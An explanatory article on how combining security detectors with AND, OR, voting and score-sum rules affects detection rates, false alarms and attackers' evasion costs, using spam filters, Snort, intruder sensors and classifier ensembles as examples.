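# Combining security detectors with AND and OR: effects on adversarial robustness

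## Detectors, alarms and the two ways of combining them

A security system often runs several detectors on the same input. A mail server may check a message against a list of known spam phrases and also run a statistical text classifier on it, and a warehouse alarm unit may contain both a heat sensor and a microwave sensor. Each detector outputs yes or no, so the system needs a rule for combining the outputs. The system raises an alarm under an *OR rule* if at least one detector does, and under an *AND rule* only if every detector does.

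The choice between AND and OR affects how many attacks the system catches and how often it disturbs harmless users. It also affects how hard it is for someone to evade the system or set it off on purpose. A system's resistance to such attempts is called its *adversarial robustness*. Designers combined detectors for years before anyone studied how this affects robustness closely. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) observed that the case for combining classifiers in security products rested mainly on intuition, with some experimental support, and that nobody had yet investigated whether a combination is harder to evade.

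### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector here means any test, learned from data or written by hand, that outputs 1 for an alarm or 0 for a pass. Most detectors get there in two steps. They compute a score s(x) for the input x, higher for more suspicious inputs, and compare it with a threshold t:

d(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and d(x) = 0 if s(x) < t

A text classifier might give a message a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. That message raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.9 but passes if it is 0.95. A hand-written test such as "the subject line contains this phrase" works the same way, but with only two possible scores.

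For two detectors, A and B, the rules work out as follows.

| A | B | OR rule | AND rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ only where one detector alarms and the other does not, so the choice of rule would make no difference if the two detectors agreed on every input.

With more than two detectors, there are also rules between AND and OR. A *k-of-n rule* raises an alarm if at least k of the n detectors do, so OR is the case k = 1 and AND is the case k = n. A *score sum* adds the detectors' scores and compares the total with a single threshold instead of taking a yes-or-no answer from each detector, so a score slightly too low to trigger one detector still adds to the total.

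### Why one author's AND is another author's OR

People who write about access control tend to praise AND, while people who write about intrusion alarms tend to praise OR, for what sounds like the same reason. They mostly agree, but they use the number 1 for opposite events, granting access in the first case and raising an alarm in the second.

Take a door that opens only if a visitor's face and fingerprint both match the stored records. Its designer would naturally call this an AND rule, because 1 means "match" and the door needs two of them. Now count alarms instead. Write F for "the face matches" and P for "the fingerprint matches". The door refuses the visitor, which is its form of alarm, in exactly these cases:

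NOT (F AND P) = (NOT F) OR (NOT P)

By De Morgan's law, a door that opens only when both checks match applies an OR rule to alarms, because either mismatch keeps it shut. A door that opens on either match applies an AND rule to alarms, because it refuses a visitor only when both checks fail.

Biggio and colleagues cite an argument from biometrics that a system using face, fingerprints and speech discourages impostors because they would have to fake several traits instead of one. This holds when the system requires every trait to match. But if any one match is enough, an impostor can get in with just a good fake fingerprint, and each extra trait gives them another way in. In detection terms, a biometric false acceptance is a missed detection, and a false rejection is a false positive.

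From this point on, 1 always means alarm, and AND and OR always apply to alarms.

### Two working examples: Snort and SpamAssassin

Snort is an open-source system that uses a library of rules to inspect the packets crossing a computer network for signs of an attack. Martin Roesch's guide to writing Snort rules, which later became the basis of the Snort Project's *SNORT Users Manual* (2021), includes a rule that fires on a packet that uses the TCP protocol, is bound for port 111 and contains a certain string of four bytes. Such a packet suggests that someone is contacting mountd, a service for sharing files. A rule fires only if all its conditions hold, so each rule is internally an AND. Snort counts a packet as an attack if it matches any rule, so if each rule is one detector, Snort as a whole is an OR system. An administrator who learns of a new attack can add a rule for it without changing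 the others.

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, also consists of many small tests, several hundred in the configuration that Biggio and colleagues used. Some look for fixed features of a message. Nine of the tests come from a single text classifier, whose continuous output SpamAssassin divides into nine ranges, one per test. Each test is worth a number of points. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the points of the tests that match and classifies the message as spam if the total equals or exceeds the threshold.

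That threshold was 5 by default in versions 3.2.4 and 3.2.5, which the 2009 study used, and it is still 5 in Apache SpamAssassin 4.0.0. Suppose a message matches three tests worth 2.1, 1.7 and 1.4 points. The total is 5.2, so the filter marks the message as spam. If the sender rewrites the message so that it no longer matches the last test, the total falls to 3.8 and the message goes through, although it still matches the other two tests. Under an OR rule, either of those matches would have been enough to stop it.

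Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf* describes a threshold of 5 as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, which plots the filter's errors at different settings, recommends a value at which wrongly blocked mail is much rarer than missed spam, because most people mind losing a message far more than receiving an unwanted one.

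### Rates for ordinary use

The *detection rate* is the share of malicious inputs that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that do. Biggio and colleagues ran experiments on a public e-mail collection with 50,199 spam messages and 25,220 legitimate ones. A filter that flagged 45,179 of the spam messages would have a detection rate of 90 percent, and if it also flagged 252 of the legitimate ones, its false-positive rate would be 1 percent. The two rates need not matter equally. In one experiment, the researchers penalized blocking a legitimate message ten times as heavily as letting a spam message through.

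Physical security has its own terms for this, such as the "probability of detection" and "nuisance alarm rate" used in *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a handbook for facilities licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The handbook counts nuisance alarms per period of time, which suits a sensor that watches an empty corridor all night, since there is no list of harmless inputs to divide by. It reserves "false alarm" for nuisance alarms that the equipment itself generates, for instance through a failed component. Under the definitions above, alarms from a faulty component and from a passing rabbit are both false positives.

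### What an attacker may want, and what an attacker may know

Rates measured on a fixed set of inputs don't account for attackers who change their inputs in response to the detector. *Evasion* means changing a malicious input so that it gets past the detector but still serves the attacker's purpose. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by adding innocent-looking words to an advertisement until the filter lets it through, while keeping the sales pitch readable.

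The *evasion cost* is the smallest change that achieves this, and it depends on how one measures change. Biggio and colleagues use two measures in the same chapter. For one model they add up how far the attacker must shift the detectors' scores, and for the other they count the telltale features the attacker must remove. They acknowledge that both measures are simplifications, since some features may take more effort to remove than others, and two edits that lower the score by the same amount may take a spammer different amounts of effort.

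An attacker may also want the opposite result, a *forced false alarm*, in which a harmless input or somebody else's input raises an alarm. Anyone who can send packets to a network that runs Snort's example rule can trigger as many alarms as they like by putting the four bytes into otherwise pointless traffic for port 111. An attacker could also type spam phrases into a shop's order form so that the confirmation e-mail, which quotes them, lands in the customer's junk folder. Physical sensors have the same weakness. According to the NRC handbook, an aluminium can will set off a microwave sensor, so a trespasser could presumably cause a false alarm by putting one there.

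An *adaptive attacker* knows that the defence exists and designs the attack against it. Ordinary accuracy figures do not measure how well a system resists such an attacker. Biggio and colleagues call accuracy a "static" property because it relates to one fixed strategy, the one attackers were using when the training data was collected. They plot the difficulty of evasion on a separate axis, so a system can score well on accuracy and still be easy to evade. In one of their models, the defender trains a system, the attacker studies it and adjusts, the defender adds detectors, and the two sides continue taking turns.

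How well the attacker can adjust depends on their access to the detectors. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the detectors, including the weights and the threshold. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. For example, a spammer can open an account with a mail provider, send drafts to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Biggio and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge because this is the worst case for the defender, but they acknowledge that it is unrealistic in practice.

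Open-source systems fall between white-box and black-box. Anyone can download SpamAssassin and read its default points, but an administrator can change any of them, and the text classifier depends on the mail used to train it. A spammer can still tune a message against a private copy and hope that it also gets past the victim's version. An attack *transfers* when an input made to fool one detector also fools another.

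### Safety trips and intruder sensors

Engineers faced the choice between AND and OR well before e-mail filters existed. A chemical plant or nuclear reactor has a protective system that shuts it down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Green (1972), in *Quantitative Assessments of System Reliability*, described the two ways such a system can go wrong. It can fail to operate when needed, which is a safety hazard, or it can shut the plant down unnecessarily, which Green called a hazard in the availability sense. In a security detector, the corresponding errors are a missed attack and a false positive.

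Plant designers install redundant channels and combine their outputs by voting. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can trip the plant, which is an OR rule. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, both must signal a trip, which is an AND rule. The wiring can mislead because, by De Morgan's laws, an OR rule for tripping the plant is an AND rule for keeping the current on. Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture* describes a one-out-of-two system as two switches in series. Current flows only if both stay closed, so opening either one shuts the plant down. For a two-out-of-two trip, the refining magazine PTQ (2024) describes two channels in parallel, where current still flows through one if the other opens.

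With one-out-of-two, the plant is unprotected only if both devices fail, but it trips unnecessarily twice as often as with a single device. Managers like two-out-of-two for its low cost and few spurious trips, but the safety consultancy Kenexis points out that its probability of failure is twice that of one device. Some reactors combine the two rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a "one out of two taken twice" logic, in which four switches monitor the water level in the reactor vessel, two in each of two trip channels. One switch can trip its own channel, but the reactor shuts down only if both channels trip. In symbols, this is (A1 OR A2) AND (B1 OR B2). Operators can then test a sensor while the reactor runs, and a single faulty switch cannot shut the reactor down.

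This arithmetic concerns equipment that fails by accident, such as a switch with welded contacts. Intruder alarms face people who plan to defeat them. The Department of Energy's *Complementary Intrusion Detection Sensors*, a short official definition, therefore lists "vulnerability to defeat" as a third property of a sensor combination, alongside the probability of detection and the nuisance alarm rate.

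The standard combined detector is the dual-technology sensor, usually a passive infrared detector, which responds to heat, in one casing with a microwave or ultrasonic detector. Most units use an AND rule, so they raise an alarm only if both detectors respond within a few seconds of each other. Heat from sunlight may set off the infrared detector, and ripples in the air may set off the ultrasonic one, but neither alone triggers an alarm. Bowen and colleagues warn that an intruder who defeats either detector defeats the unit. They advise against ever substituting one such unit for two separately installed sensors in a high-security site.

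Their account of the OR version is less explicit. They write that either sensor can raise the alarm without the other, much as if there were two separate sensors in the same spot, so an intruder has to deal with both. Michael Rack, managing director of the UK arm of the sensor maker Senstar-Stellar, wrote in a design primer for the trade magazine *Security Management Today* that under AND the defeat of either sensor means no alarm, while under OR the intruder must defeat both. The US military's design criteria, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), also call the OR configuration "more secure" and allow dual-technology sensors in vaults and secure rooms only if they operate under OR. These are engineers' judgements based on how the circuits work, not on counts of actual break-ins.

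A microwave or ultrasonic sensor responds best to someone moving straight toward or away from it, while an infrared sensor responds best to someone crossing its field of view. An intruder who walks straight toward a dual-technology unit with microwave and infrared sensors therefore produces the weakest infrared signal. Under AND, the unit may stay silent even though the microwave sensor detects the intruder. Under OR, the microwave sensor can trigger the alarm alone, and it responds best to this path.

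## Error rates when nobody is attacking

We first assume that nobody adapts to the detectors and that the detectors make mistakes independently. This means that one detector missing a malicious input doesn't change the probability that another misses it, and likewise for false positives on harmless inputs. Real detectors' mistakes are seldom independent, so we treat the error rates calculated this way as a baseline.

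### Multiplying the rates

Take n detectors, and let Dᵢ be the detection rate of detector i and Fᵢ its false-positive rate. An AND system catches an attack only if every detector does, so its detection rate is a product:

D(AND) = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An OR system misses an attack only if every detector misses it. Detector i does so with probability 1 − Dᵢ, which gives

D(OR) = 1 − (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × … × (1 − Dₙ)

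For false positives, put F in place of D in both formulas.

If two detectors each catch 90 percent of attacks and flag 1 percent of harmless inputs, combining them with OR catches 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of attacks and flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent of harmless inputs. Combining them with AND catches 0.9² = 81 percent of attacks and flags 0.01² = 0.01 percent of harmless inputs.

| Detectors | OR: detection | OR: false positives | AND: detection | AND: false positives |
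| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 1.99% | 81% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 4.9% | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

Nobody should expect the last figure from real detectors, since some harmless inputs look odd to all five.

### Comparing the rules at the same false-positive rate

In the table, OR catches more attacks than AND, but its false-positive rate is 199 times as high. The table therefore can't show which rule catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate. In practice, an operator has a limit on false alarms, called a *false-positive budget*, and adjusts the thresholds until the whole system meets it.

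This re-tuning pushes the two rules in opposite directions. Under OR, every detector adds its own false positives, so each has to be stricter than it would be alone. Under AND, the other detectors must confirm each alarm, so each can be looser. For n equally good independent detectors and a total budget b, each detector may have a false-positive rate of

1 − (1 − b)^(1/n) under OR, which is roughly b/n, and b^(1/n) under AND.

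If a system of five detectors may flag at most 0.1 percent of harmless inputs, each detector may flag about 0.02 percent of them under OR and about 25 percent under AND.

How many attacks each system then catches depends on how the scores are distributed. Later sections also use the following example with two detectors. Each detector's score follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 on harmless inputs and 4 on malicious inputs. The two scores are independent within each group, and the budget for the whole system is 0.1 percent. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

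With **OR**, the system's false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the rate for each detector. Setting this to 0.001 gives a p of about 0.05 percent. A harmless score exceeds 3.29 with that probability, so each detector's threshold is 3.29. A malicious score falls below the threshold with probability Φ(3.29 − 4) = Φ(−0.71), about 23.9 percent. Both scores fall below it in 0.239² = 5.7 percent of attacks, and the system detects the other 94.3 percent.

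With **AND**, p² = 0.001, so p is about 3.16 percent and each threshold drops to 1.86. A malicious score exceeds that threshold with probability Φ(4 − 1.86) = Φ(2.14), about 98.4 percent, so both scores exceed it in 0.984² = 96.8 percent of attacks.

**Score sum.** The means and variances of independent normal variables add, so the total has mean 0 on harmless inputs and mean 8 on malicious ones. Both distributions have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. A normal variable is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean 0.1 percent of the time, so the threshold is 3.09 × 1.414 = 4.37. A malicious total exceeds this threshold with probability Φ((8 − 4.37)/1.414) = Φ(2.57), about 99.5 percent.

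| System, at 0.1% false positives | Threshold | Detection rate | Missed per 1,000 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 3.09 | 81.9% | 181 |
| OR | 3.29 each | 94.3% | 57 |
| AND | 1.86 each | 96.8% | 32 |
| Score sum | 4.37 on the total | 99.5% | 5 |

AND now misses fewer attacks than OR, the reverse of their order in the fixed-threshold figures, but this depends on the false-positive budget. If the operator could accept false positives on 5 percent of harmless inputs, OR would miss about 4 attacks in 10,000 and AND about 12. The two rules perform equally at a budget of about 0.8 percent, where each misses about 0.8 percent of attacks.

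The score sum beats both AND and OR because scores just below a detector's threshold still count towards the total. For example, if an attack scores 3.2 and 1.7, OR misses it because neither score reaches 3.29, and AND misses it because the second score is below 1.86. The sum catches it because the total of 4.9 is well over the threshold of 4.37.

### ROC curves and the likelihood ratio

Changing a detector's threshold changes both its false-positive rate and its detection rate. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots these rates for every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. In the example, a single detector with a threshold of 3.09 gives the point (0.1%, 81.9%), and lowering the threshold to 2.33 moves it to (1%, 95.3%). A perfect detector would be in the top left corner, and one that guesses at random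 lies on the diagonal. At a given false-positive rate, the system with the higher curve is better.

An operator can also reach ROC points between those of two existing detectors by choosing at random, for each input, which detector to obey. Scott, Niranjan and Prager, in *Realisable Classifiers*, used such random mixtures to reach the *convex hull* of the ROC points, the outline of a string stretched over them. A new combination rule therefore improves on these mixtures only if its point lies above that hull.

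The best possible curve follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability among malicious inputs divided by its probability among harmless ones. According to the lemma, if a rule raises an alarm exactly when this ratio exceeds a cutoff, no other rule with the same or a lower false-positive rate detects a larger share of malicious inputs.

With two yes-or-no detectors there are only four observations to rank. For the pair with 90 percent detection and 1 percent false positives, they look like this:

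| A | B | Share of malicious inputs | Share of harmless inputs | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 0.01% | 8,100 |
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 0.99% | 9.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 0.99% | 9.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 98.01% | 0.01 |

Raising an alarm on an output pattern increases both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so the operator should start with the pattern that adds the most detection relative to false positives. That pattern is 1-1, and flagging it alone is the AND rule. Flagging the two mixed patterns as well is the OR rule. If flagging every input with a given pattern would exceed the false-positive limit, then under the lemma the system should flag a random fraction of them. At a limit of 0.1 percent, the system would flag every 1-1 input and about 4.5 percent of the inputs on which the detectors disagree, for a detection rate of 81.8 percent. AND and OR are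 thus two points on the same curve, and the false-positive limit determines which is closer to the optimal rule.

The lemma also explains the result for the score sum. With scores x₁ and x₂ from the normal distributions above, the likelihood ratio is

exp(4(x₁ + x₂) − 16)

The likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the scores and rises with it. A threshold on the sum is therefore a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so no rule can exceed 99.5 percent detection at this false positive rate. If the variances differed or the scores were correlated, thresholding the plain sum would generally not be optimal.

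### When neither AND nor OR is on the best curve

With n detectors there are 2ⁿ output patterns and 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, since a rule may raise or withhold the alarm for each pattern. There are 16 rules for two detectors and more than four billion for five. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar showed in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (2007) that ranking the patterns by likelihood ratio eliminates most of these rules. The best ROC curve needs at most 2ⁿ + 1 of them, including "always alarm" and "never alarm", and choosing randomly between neighbouring rules gives the points in between.

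They also proved that AND and OR always belong to this set if the detectors are independent and each has a higher detection rate than false-positive rate. Then the all-ones pattern must have the highest ratio and the all-zeros pattern the lowest. AND flags only the all-ones pattern, and OR flags everything except the all-zeros pattern, so each rule is at one end of the useful range, and both points lie strictly above the convex hull of the separate detectors.

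When the detectors are not independent, AND and OR can both be suboptimal. As an example, Barreno and his co-authors constructed a small distribution in which detector 1 catches 70 percent of attacks with 20 percent false positives, while detector 2 catches 42.5 percent with 40 percent false positives, barely better than chance.

| Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Share of malicious inputs | Share of harmless inputs | Likelihood ratio |
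| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

AND detects 32.5 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 10 percent. A rule that raises an alarm only when detector 1 fires and detector 2 stays silent detects 37.5 percent at the same false-positive rate. OR detects 80 percent at a false-positive rate of 50 percent, while a random mixture of two better rules would detect 82 percent at that rate.

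In the second constructed example, the best rule for a false-positive rate of 20 percent is to raise an alarm whenever the two detectors agree, even when both classify the input as harmless. This rule detects 70 percent of attacks, while the better detector alone detects 60 percent at twice the false-positive rate. No vote with positive weights can express this rule, because in such a vote an extra alarm from one detector cannot make a system alarm less likely.

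Using the method on real data requires estimating how often each pattern occurs. Barreno and colleagues did this by counting patterns in training data, using five standard classifiers and four public data sets, none of them about security. On the test data, the combined curve lay above those of all five classifiers. The computation took under a minute for 20 classifiers, but the number of patterns doubles with each added classifier, and they estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half. They also left open how well the method works when the estimates are poor. This is a serious concern with attack data, because many patterns will occur only once or twice among the known attacks, or never.

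### Searching for rules on intrusion data

*Iterative Boolean combination* is a shortcut for finding good rules without ranking every pattern. Khreich, Granger and colleagues developed it in *Iterative Boolean combination of classifiers in the ROC space* (2010) for software that looks for intrusions in the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. They argued that earlier methods using only AND and OR assume independent detectors and well-shaped ROC curves, and that these assumptions often fail.

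The search starts with two scoring models and tries many thresholds for each, with every threshold yielding one yes-or-no detector. It then combines the detectors in pairs using every Boolean function that involves both outputs, including those with NOT, and keeps the results that raise the convex hull. It combines these with the detectors from a third model, then a fourth and so on, and repeats the process until nothing improves or it reaches a set limit.

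Islam (2020), in *On the Use of Software Tracing and Boolean Combination of Ensemble Classifiers*, tested Boolean combinations of detectors on ADFA-LD, a public collection of such request sequences from a Linux system. He trained 20 hidden Markov models, which estimate how probable a sequence is under normal operation, on 833 normal sequences. He chose and tested the combination rules on a second set of 4,373 normal sequences and 60 attacks. He compared the iterative search with an exhaustive search over pairs and with his own version, which discards near-duplicate models first. The table shows his results when he chose the rules on one fifth of the second set and tested them on the rest. The second column gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

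| Search | Area under the ROC curve | Detection at no more than 0.2% false positives | Time to combine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 0.980 | 38.3% | 16,364 seconds |
| Iterative | 0.979 | 25.4% | 11 seconds |
| Iterative, after discarding near-duplicates | 0.978 | 37.5% | 6 seconds, plus 1.9 for discarding |

All three areas under the ROC curve are close to perfect, but every method missed more than 60 percent of the attacks when the false-positive rate was strictly limited. The area averages over all false-positive rates, most of which are higher than any operator would accept.

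The ranking of the three is much less certain. When Islam chose the rules on four fifths of the data instead, detection rose to 45.0, 41.7 and 50.0 percent respectively. But each test then contained only 12 attacks, so the gap between the two iterative methods is one attack per test. He also compared the searches only with one another, not with plain AND or OR. *Boolean Combination of Classifiers in the ROC Space* (Khreich and colleagues, 2010) claims that the iterative method does significantly better than AND and OR, especially when training data are scarce and unbalanced.

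### Why rare attacks favour AND

The false-positive budget depends on how common attacks are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. If the site had two intrusions a day and each left traces in ten records, the share of malicious records, called the *base rate*, would be 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

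If the two detectors from the start of this section screen these records with their thresholds unchanged, combining them with OR flags about 20 malicious records and 19,900 harmless ones a day, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 is real. Combining them with AND flags about 16 malicious records and 100 harmless ones, so about one alarm in seven is real. Compared with OR, AND misses about four more malicious records a day but raises about 19,800 fewer false alarms.

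In general, if π is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, F dominates this expression. Axelsson calculated that with perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 percent of alarms at his site would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70 percent lowers that share only to 58 percent, while raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2 percent even with perfect detection. He expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms long before that point, but he based this on studies of power station and factory operators because nobody had tested it in computer security.

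The costs of the two errors matter as well. Suppose a missed malicious record does C times as much harm as a false alarm. An alarm on a given output pattern is then worthwhile if

likelihood ratio > (1 − π) / (π × C)

At Axelsson's base rate, the right-hand side is about 50,000/C. The pattern 1-1, with a ratio of 8,100, justifies an alarm once C exceeds about 6, while the mixed patterns, with a ratio of 9.1, justify one only once C exceeds about 5,500. AND is therefore the best way to combine these two detectors when C is between those values, and OR is best when C is higher. If one record in 100 were malicious, OR would be best once C exceeded about 11.

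This pressure is weak where attacks are common. In the e-mail collection that Biggio and colleagues used, two-thirds of the messages were spam, and with the same pair of detectors about 99 percent of OR alarms would be correct. The pressure is also less direct where operators can adjust the thresholds, because a stricter OR system can have as few false positives as an AND system. Rare attacks then require a low false positive rate, and whether AND detects more attacks at that rate depends on the scores. In the two-score example, AND detects more when the allowed false positive rate is below about 0.8 percent.

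Published test results can hide the effect, because researchers often test on equal numbers of harmless and malicious inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos (2018) built three detectors for images that had been altered slightly to make a neural network misread a handwritten digit. The alterations targeted the network and not the detectors, so this test, too, had no adaptive attacker. They tested four ways of combining the detectors on 2,000 real and 2,000 altered images. In the table below, the detection rates and the third column come from the paper. The other two columns are calculated from these, and the last assumes that one image in 1,000 is altered.

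| Alarm if | Detection rate | Alarms that are correct, half of images altered | False-positive rate | Alarms that are correct, 1 in 1,000 altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any detector fires (OR) | 99.4% | 83.6% | 19.5% | 1 in 200 |
| at least two fire | 91.8% | 95.5% | 4.3% | 1 in 48 |
| the histogram detector and at least one other fire | 89.6% | 98.8% | 1.1% | 1 in 13 |
| all three fire (AND) | 60.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 1 in 6 |

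At the lower base rate, 199 of every 200 alarms from OR would be false. OR seems quite usable on the balanced test set, where one alarm in six is false.

The third rule, which is based on which mistakes the detectors shared, flags an image only when the histogram detector and at least one of the other two flag it. The histogram detector, which examines how strongly the network's first layer responds, had few false positives, and the other two detectors rarely shared them. Those two had many false positives in common, so agreement between them was weaker evidence. The third rule removed most of the false positives that OR produced and still caught nearly nine in ten altered images, compared with six in ten for full AND.

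## What an attacker must defeat under each rule

Suppose a spammer's advertisement sets off every detector on a mail server. The spammer can reword it in countless ways, although many of the rewordings would no longer sell anything. Let E₁ be the set of working versions that pass detector 1, E₂ the set that pass detector 2, and so on up to Eₙ. An OR system lets a message through only if every detector passes it, so the spammer needs a version that belongs to all the sets at once, which is their *intersection*:

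E(OR) = E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ

An AND system lets a message through if even one detector passes it, so any version from any of the sets will do. Together these versions form the *union*:

E(AND) = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

Adding a detector never makes an OR system easier to evade, because it can't enlarge the set of inputs that evade every detector. It also never makes an AND system harder to evade, because it can't shrink the set of inputs that evade at least one detector. This holds even if the detectors make the same mistakes, but it assumes that the operator keeps the existing thresholds, because re-tuning them to a false-positive budget changes which inputs evade each detector.

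### The cheapest evasion

To turn these sets into costs, one needs a measure of change. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, start from the input the attacker would most like to send and measure how far an altered version is from it. They mainly use a weighted sum over the features of the input:

cost(x) = c₁|x₁ − a₁| + c₂|x₂ − a₂| + …

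Here a is the ideal attack, x is the altered version, and each weight c reflects how much the attacker minds changing that feature. In a spam message, the link to the seller's website would have a large weight. A feature the attacker cannot change has infinite weight.

Let Cᵢ be the evasion cost for detector i alone, defined as the greatest lower bound on the costs of inputs in Eᵢ. An attacker can get arbitrarily close to Cᵢ but not reach it, because an input exactly on the threshold still raises an alarm. If Eᵢ is empty, Cᵢ is infinite.

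**Under AND, the evasion cost equals the smallest Cᵢ.** The attacker needs to evade only one detector and can choose the one with the smallest Cᵢ, so the cost is no higher than that. It is no lower because every input in the union belongs to some Eᵢ and so has a cost of at least the corresponding Cᵢ.

**Under OR, the evasion cost is at least the largest Cᵢ.** Every input in the intersection belongs to every Eᵢ, including the one with the largest Cᵢ.

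If three detectors take 2, 5 and 9 edits to evade separately, an attacker needs only two edits under AND but at least nine under OR. Replacing the third detector with one that takes 50 edits to evade raises the OR minimum to 50 and leaves the AND minimum at two. Dual-technology sensors wired for AND have the same weakness, since an intruder has to evade only one of the two technologies.

Under AND, an attack that sets off exactly one of the two detectors needs no edits to evade detection. With the earlier pair of independent detectors that each catch 90 percent of attacks, this is true of 18 percent of attacks.

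The OR bound is useful for proving that a system is safe. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, studied groups of neural networks that read handwritten digits. Under what they call unanimity, the system accepts a label only if all its models agree, and otherwise rejects the image. If a rejection counts as an alarm, this works like an OR system, since one model that keeps to the right label is enough to stop the attack. Proving that no change up to a given size can fool one of the models on an image therefore proves that no such change can fool the whole group. Jonas and Evans warn that this method may greatly underestimate a group's robustness if its models are vulnerable in mostly different places, because there might be no small change that fools them all, even if a different small change fools each one.

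### How far OR can exceed the bound

Under the OR rule, the effort an attacker needs equals the largest Cᵢ only if they can evade the hardest detector in a way that also evades the others with no extra effort. Otherwise they need more, and how much more depends on whether changes that help against one detector help or hurt against another.

The smallest change that evades every detector is easy to calculate when the detectors are linear, because each has a flat boundary with alarms on one side and passes on the other. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) shows that several linear classifiers divide the input space into convex regions, one for each combination of outputs. The smallest change is the shortest move into the region where every detector passes the input.

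Take two linear detectors and a malicious input at distance d from both boundaries. Let u₁ and u₂ be vectors of length 1, each perpendicular to one boundary and pointing towards the side that passes, and let θ be the angle between them. A change v brings the input to or beyond both boundaries if

v · u₁ ≥ d and v · u₂ ≥ d

Adding the two conditions gives v · (u₁ + u₂) ≥ 2d. The vector u₁ + u₂ has length 2 cos(θ/2), and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

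length of v ≥ d / cos(θ/2)

A move of this length in the direction halfway between u₁ and u₂ reaches both boundaries, so the formula gives the exact minimum distance the attacker must move. Under AND, that distance is d whatever the angle between u₁ and u₂.

| Angle between the detectors | Evasion cost under OR | Opening angle of the region that passes both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | d | 180° |
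| 60° | 1.15d | 120° |
| 90° | 1.41d | 90° |
| 120° | 2d | 60° |
| 150° | 3.86d | 30° |
| 180° | impossible | no region |

At 0 degrees the two boundaries coincide and the second detector adds nothing. Beyond 90 degrees, changes that help the attacker evade one detector make the other more likely to catch them. For example, a spammer might pad a message with innocent words to get past a text classifier, but the added length could set off a second detector that looks for unusually long messages. Beyond 120 degrees, evading both detectors requires a larger change than the two separate evasions added together.

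The last column of the table shows the drawback for the defender. Harmless inputs must fall within the same wedge to avoid an alarm, and the wedge narrows as evasion gets harder. At 180 degrees, no input can pass both detectors, so every input raises an alarm.

A system can let some inputs through and still be impossible to evade, if those inputs are of no use to the attacker. For example, a house might have one door and one window, each with its own sensor. A burglar can easily evade either sensor alone by using the other entrance. Under an OR rule, the burglar can't get in undetected without tampering with the sensors. People who stay outside set off neither sensor, but staying outside is no use to a burglar. An AND rule would be useless here because a burglar who enters only once sets off only one sensor.

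Detectors are seldom equally far away. If the boundaries are at distances d₁ and d₂, with d₁ smaller, a straight move past the farther boundary also takes the attacker past the nearer one as long as d₂ cos θ ≥ d₁. The cost is then just d₂. At wider angles, it is

√(d₁² + d₂² − 2d₁d₂ cos θ) / sin θ

With distances of 3 and 5, the weaker detector adds nothing under OR until the angle exceeds about 53 degrees. The distance an attacker must move under OR is 5.8 at 90 degrees and 8.1 at 120 degrees. Under AND, it remains 3.

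Two linear detectors that use entirely different features are at right angles, so with distance measured in a straight line, evading both costs 1.41d. The result changes if costs add up across features, as in the weighted sum above. Passing detector i then requires changes worth at least Cᵢ to the features it uses, and none of those changes helps with any other detector. The total cost is

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

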